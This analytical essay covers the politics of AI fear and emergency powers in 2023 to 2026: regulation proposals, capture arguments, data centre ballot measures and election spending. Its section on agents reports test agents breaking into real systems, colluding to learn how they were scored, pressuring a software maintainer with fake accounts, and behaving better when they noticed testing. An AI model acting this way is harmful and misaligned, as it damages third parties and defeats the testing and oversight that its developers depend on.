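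Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that American presidents get most of their emergency powers from Congress and that these powers do not override constitutional rights. This is an important difference from Article 48, although Notice & Comment, a law blog, describes a resemblance in the Trump administration's reliance on emergency declarations. Congress finds it hard to take its powers back. In 2019 both houses voted to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution, and they lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

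Narrower emergency powers may reduce leaders' temptation to exploit crises. *Emergency Powers in Democracies and International Conflict* finds that democracies with stronger emergency powers are more likely to enter conflicts. To reduce bias from reverse causality, it uses differences in how detailed countries' constitutions are, which probably don't depend on the threats the countries face.

South Korea's legislature gave the clearest recent example of an audience rejecting a leader's claim of emergency. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, accusing the opposition of siding with North Korea. Soldiers entered the parliament building, but 190 of the 300 legislators got in, some by climbing fences, and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it within hours, and the Constitutional Court later removed him from office. The Recursive, a business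 publication, quotes an observer who calls this "the system working" and contrasts it with El Salvador.

None of the cross-country studies described here measured whether people agreed on the future they wanted, so none can show that a shared vision limits abuse. A good test would compare countries that faced a similar crisis under similar laws but whose people had agreed to different degrees beforehand. COVID-19 was such a crisis, and V-Dem has recorded the violations, but researchers still need a survey from before 2020 that asked people in many countries what future they wanted and what they thought others wanted.

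The nearest evidence comes from research on political division. In a 2020 study, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between imaginary candidates, some of whom proposed undemocratic measures. They estimated that only about 3.5% of voters would realistically punish a candidate for such a proposal, because most cared more about party and policy. If people wanted similar things, they might more readily abandon a leader who broke the rules, because the alternative would frighten them less, but they might also trust their leaders too much.

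Agreement on a few rules may be enough to stop a president from abusing emergency powers. Eighteen of the 190 South Korean legislators who voted to end martial law belonged to President Yoon's party. They disagreed with the opposition about North Korea, taxes and much else, but both sides thought a president should not send soldiers into parliament.

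## Fear in the politics of AI, 2023 to 2026

American politicians, companies and campaigners raised several alarms about AI between 2023 and 2026. Some people feared AI itself, some feared that China would get ahead, and many feared higher electricity bills. These fears had different grounds and helped different people, and a remedy for one often did nothing about the others.

### A resignation and a "panic"

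On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

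Employees had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), this time important staff who were still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours.

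David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thought the fears were overblown. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The column in The Alpena News that accused both parties of using AI as a bogeyman went further, implying that politicians were stirring up the fear on purpose.

People who call a panic manufactured are claiming both that the public is too afraid and that somebody made it so for gain. There is little sign that anybody created this fear in September. Pew's figures on public concern had barely changed since 2023, so Coxon's warning reached people who were already worried. He also gave up a job that probably paid very well, which suggests he was sincere but isn't evidence that his warning was correct.

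### What the agents did

Whether people were too afraid depends partly on what had happened that summer. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investigation published in August by METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

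Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems.

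In July, a UK AI Security Institute test went wrong when a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a replay of the scenario that tested whether the model would behave better if it didn't believe it was in a simulation. When told that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

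These incidents are good evidence that companies could not reliably contain their own agents, but much weaker evidence for Coxon's larger fear, because they did little damage. Amodei (2026) tried to connect the incidents to that fear in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved equally badly could do catastrophic harm. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

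His forecast depends on agents becoming more capable and on companies not correcting the agents' behaviour in the meantime. The first seems safe to assume for a year, but the second is largely up to the companies. Few warnings about AI have a deadline, but this one does, so people will be able to judge by September 2027 whether he was too worried.

The incidents did not frighten the public much by themselves. OpenAI's announcement caused a stir in July, but the larger alarm came in September, when an insider told people how to interpret it. Theories of crisis exploitation would predict this, whether or not the insider is an opportunist.

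A law that only required approval before release would have come too late to prevent these incidents, because the agents broke out while companies were testing them. OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the problem more directly by pausing some of their tests and adding monitoring. The pause that Sanders wanted would have gone further, but it would also have delayed any benefits from the next models.

### Baptists and bootleggers

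Some critics had argued long before these incidents that fear of AI was good for business. Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that his investment firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed in 1983 that two groups benefited from American states' bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because the legal shops were closed.

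In Andreessen's account, the Baptists of AI sincerely believe it could destroy humanity, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and free, open-source models. He expected the bootleggers to get what they wanted, "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors".

His main evidence was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. Campaigners had wanted to break up banks that were too big to fail, and after the act those banks were bigger than ever. But JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had each taken over a large failing rival in 2008, so the act can't explain all of their growth.

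Andreessen suggested that anyone paid to worry about AI is probably a bootlegger. By that standard, so is anyone who profits from dismissing those worries, including Andreessen himself. His firm invests in AI start-ups, and he and his partner Ben Horowitz later each gave $25 million to a political network that wants light regulation.

Who profits from a rule doesn't determine whether the rule is good. Bootleggers made fortunes from Prohibition, but that had no bearing on whether alcohol was harmful. Andreessen accepted this, and said that people should also judge the arguments on their merits. His own argument was that "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals" and that it would no more come alive than a toaster would. That argument looks much weaker after the break-in at Hugging Face, where agents that were not alive pursued an aim nobody had given them.

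### Two charges of capture

Amodei set out a plan for legislation at the end of November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks Congress to adopt five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must test their models and submit to audits.
3. Independent evaluators must work inside each company with much the same access as its employees.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI.
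5. Companies must pace the most advanced development so that safety work can keep up.

Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. With a 90-day wait, a company that could otherwise produce a new generation every three months would produce two a year instead of four. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases.

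Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his main reason, that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in revenue, but half that of a start-up with $40 million.

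The obvious reply is to exempt small companies. In an October post, Sacks had already criticised one such attempt, a bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Sacks accepted that some of its ideas might be reasonable for the largest developers, but thought the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

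A rough calculation supports his point about the threshold. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training a model with 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and more start-ups will be able to as chips improve. This is a reason to raise the threshold from time to time, but a much weaker reason to have no law.

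VandeHei and Allen report a different reply from advocates of AI safety, who say that small models are dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards. Their reply answers Sacks on the need for rules but strengthens his point about who would pay for them. Legislators cannot set a threshold that both exempts small developers to protect competition and includes them to reduce the danger.

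Critics on the left also accused Amodei of serving his own company, but they wanted stricter regulation. Dave Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, but writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) also favours regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

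Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators' pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator who does similar work in the same office for $80,000 will eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's backers instead pay the evaluator as much as its staff earn, he has the same reasons as the staff to please the company. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that Enron paid handsomely and that approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed in 2001.

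Amodei's November plan addresses part of this problem, because the law would require evaluators and a company could not send them away when they became inconvenient. The plan would still need funding that the companies don't control. Bank supervision offers a model, since banks pay fees to a public agency that employs the supervisors.

In September Sacks had asked why the companies needed Washington's permission if they wanted to slow down, a question Bolt (2026) took up enthusiastically in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. One reason is the assurance game, in which a company that slows down alone may just lose its place. Another is competition law, because rivals who agree to restrict their output can end up in court. Amodei made this point himself when he wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support.

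Sacks was right that companies could act on their own. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, and Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that it was already applying a 14-day version of the speed limit internally. Both steps slowed its own work, which counts against the idea that its warnings were only marketing, but 14 days is much less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants from everyone.

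It is less clear who gained than either charge of capture suggests. Anthropic would gain if Congress passed rules that its rivals found harder to meet. Start-ups and their investors gain from the absence of rules, and Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive investments in AI. Nobody had won by early December, as the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September but Congress had passed no law. The companies' warnings had not made them popular in Washington either. Curi (2026) found in *Washington's message to AI execs* that officials there increasingly saw AI leaders as a political liability.

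### The race with China

People who wanted faster development feared that China would build the most powerful AI first. Many who wanted to slow down shared this fear. Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His plan therefore combines slower progress at home with strict limits on selling advanced chips to China.

The American lead over China in AI was small enough to worry about. On 3 December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A single 90-day wait could use up a lead of that size. But the leading American companies had stronger models that they had not released, so their real lead was probably longer. American companies have also accused Chinese rivals of training on their models' answers.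 If that is how China keeps up, slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too.

There are commercial interests here too. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spent 2026 arguing with Amodei about China and open-source AI. Nvidia makes money selling chips to Chinese companies, while Anthropic faces weaker competition when those companies can't buy them. Both men may well believe what they say, but neither is a neutral judge of how great the danger is.

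Despite the fear of falling behind, the White House agreed with China in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei praised. The hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would help the developers in the assurance game less, because neither side would learn how fast the other was moving.

Trump applied the same fear to American towns. In August he wrote on Truth Social that the only reason for communities not to want data centres "is if they want to end up being backwards and poor". Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, does get more than a third of its general revenue from them. But it was among the richest counties in America before most of them arrived, and a large data centre needs few permanent staff once it is built.

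A town that refuses a data centre can still use AI, because its residents can use data centres in other states. Each town therefore has a reason to hope that the data centre goes somewhere else. Trump's warning makes more sense for the country as a whole. If every town refused, companies would have to build abroad or build less, and the United States might fall behind. A government could pay towns to accept data centres, but calling the others backward doesn't change their reasons for refusing.

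### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 measures about data centres, most of them local. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts only one result in the industry's favour. Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Five Ohio communities banned data centres outright, and four banned those that use more than 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes.

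Measures like these appear on the ballot where somebody already objects to a data centre, so their 40 victories out of 41 cannot be generalised to all American towns. Polls nonetheless suggest broad opposition. In a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and in an October poll, 71% of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on new ones.

Voters were mostly afraid of local problems. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control, and Trapnell adds water and noise. None of these has much to do with rogue agents or superintelligence. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy quoted in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), says that many people now judge data centres by their experience of living near one. Such experience is an unusually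 good basis for fear, so the charge of manufactured panic is least convincing here. Some voters were also angry about the power of technology companies, which they could not vote on directly.

A local ban on data centres protects residents from noise and the loss of farmland, but it protects them less from high electricity bills. Ohio shares a power grid with about a dozen other states, so a data centre in Virginia can raise prices in Ohio. Making the companies pay for the new power lines would be a better remedy for high bills. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, sponsored a bill to protect ordinary customers from those costs, but it failed to pass.

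Democrats gained most from the data center issue. Sherrod Brown, who defeated Husted, called him "the face of data centers" and accused him of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham after nicknaming her "Data Center Darline". The new Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had all promised to pause construction.

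Publicising a rise in electricity bills is ordinary politics rather than opportunism. A statewide halt is harder to defend if new power lines and fairer charges would have been enough. But the governors will not take office until January 2027, and a moratorium could be short. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, warned that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", which sounds more like a threat than a policy.

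### What the money bought

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections, campaigned over AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its largest donors include Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 races for Congress. According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres.

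| Spender | Purpose | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Alex Bores in a New York Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| Public First | For Bores | About $15 million | Bores lost |
| Leading the Future | For Darline Graham in South Carolina | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Democratic campaigns and allies | Against data centres | $140 million | Democrats won both houses of Congress |

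Bores had co-written a New York law on AI safety, but his defeat was not a clear victory for the industry's money. Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which would mean that Leading the Future had helped publicise the cause it opposed.

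The network became more careful after that. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing their tactics in response to opposition from both parties. Only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's figures as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The group would have had less reason to route money this way if it had expected voters to like its message.

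Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Because candidates in those seats were expected to win anyway, the group's win rate is weak evidence of its influence. Altman had concluded by October that AI money in politics was not working.

### Thirteen of fifteen

Newsweek used votes and public statements to score every member of Congress on AI, from 1 for a sceptic to 5 for a "booster". By the morning after the election, 15 House Republicans had lost their seats, and 13 of them were boosters. Newsweek concluded that the members keenest on AI were the most likely to lose.

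That conclusion requires knowing the share of boosters among all House Republicans, which Newsweek didn't give. The table assumes that 200 House Republicans ran for re-election and shows what the defeat of 13 boosters and two other members would mean for different shares.

| Boosters among the 200 | Boosters who lost | Others who lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (50%) | 13.0% | 2.0% |
| 140 (70%) | 9.3% | 3.3% |
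| 174 (87%) | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 190 (95%) | 6.8% | 20.0% |

If half of House Republicans were boosters, a booster was more than six times as likely to lose as a Republican who wasn't. If 87% were boosters, being one made no visible difference, and if 95% were, boosters were less likely to lose than the rest. The real share may well have been high, since House and Senate Republicans together averaged 3.64 on data centres, against 1.97 for Democrats.

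The national swing is another problem, because a Republican who won by 4 points in 2024 would lose by 2 if the whole country moved 6 points towards the Democrats, whatever her views on AI. Members in marginal seats lose first in such a year, and they may differ in many ways from colleagues in safe seats. A fair test would compare boosters with other Republicans who won by similar margins last time. If the boosters' margins fell by 8 points and the others' by 6, AI might account for the difference.

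In its Senate figures, Newsweek describes two boosters among five defeated Republicans as 60%, when the share is 40%. It may also have counted Graham, whom it singled out for the donations she received from the AI industry rather than for her score.

The super PACs provide better evidence. According to Stan, Fortune found that most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races had lost. If voters had mainly been punishing enthusiasm for AI, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. The candidates' party seems to have mattered more, though Fortune's tally covers few races. Voters also had rising prices, corruption and Trump to consider, and the Democratic advertisements combined these issues. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that anger over data centres helped Democrats to win.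 That is plausible, but the ballot measures show the anger much more clearly than the congressional races do.

### What the campaigns promised

Hardly anyone described to voters how they would live with AI. Trump's most quoted line about data centres was about what would happen to people who refused them. His administration also presented AI as a source of economic growth, but people wanted to know who would benefit from it. Democrats promised lower bills and less corruption, which many people want but would want just as much in a country without AI.

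The executives came closer to a positive vision. In his September essay, Amodei repeats the hopes of *Machines of Loving Grace*, including cures for most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, but turns to the dangers after a paragraph or so. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains that Amodei asserts such benefits instead of arguing for them. Altman and Brockman published a memo on the same day as Amodei's November plan, but it mainly proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Andreessen offered ordinary workers more in his 2023 essay, where he predicted falling prices and rising wages, but the network he funds campaigned for a national law instead of promoting those predictions.

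The Pro-Human AI Declaration had supporters in both parties, but it too consists mostly of limits. So the election took place without a shared vision. Frightened voters could have supported extreme measures, but they mostly chose to keep noisy data centres out of their towns. This fits Popper's idea of piecemeal engineering, since a town that regrets its ban can vote again. There has been no similar election in a country with a shared vision, so nobody can say whether such a vision would have led voters to choose differently.

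### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government also invoked a security threat against an AI company. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can also keep military contractors from using a company's products.

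Anthropic sued, and in August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what the company had said. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that the company requested the rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

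The government's fear has some basis. An army that relies on a model must be sure its supplier won't change the model's behaviour during an operation. But any company that updates its software could make such a change, and the dispute began with Anthropic's conditions, not with the discovery of a technical weakness. The remedy also went further than the threat required, since the Pentagon could have bought from someone else or required a fixed copy of the model on its own computers.

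In securitisation theory's terms, the government presented a contract dispute as a threat to national security and needed judges to accept this. One court did, but another did not. Other AI companies will have noticed that the government gained a way to punish a supplier that sets conditions.

### Emergency powers

Nobody seems to have gained emergency powers over AI itself by early December 2026. Amodei's proposal to let the government block training would create a strong new power, but only if Congress passed it as an ordinary law, which it had not done. In November, Democrats won the usual powers of a congressional majority, including the right to issue Markey's subpoenas.

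The fear of falling behind had already contributed to the national energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025, on his first day back in office. His reasons included the electricity that new technology would need and the importance of keeping America's technological lead. In April he named AI data centres as a cause of rising electricity demand. In May the energy department used an older emergency law to stop a coal-fired power station in Michigan from closing as planned.

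AI was only one of several reasons for these measures, and Trump had wanted to help the coal industry long before AI's demand for electricity became a concern. The order to keep the Michigan power station open could last no more than 90 days, but the department renewed it more than once.
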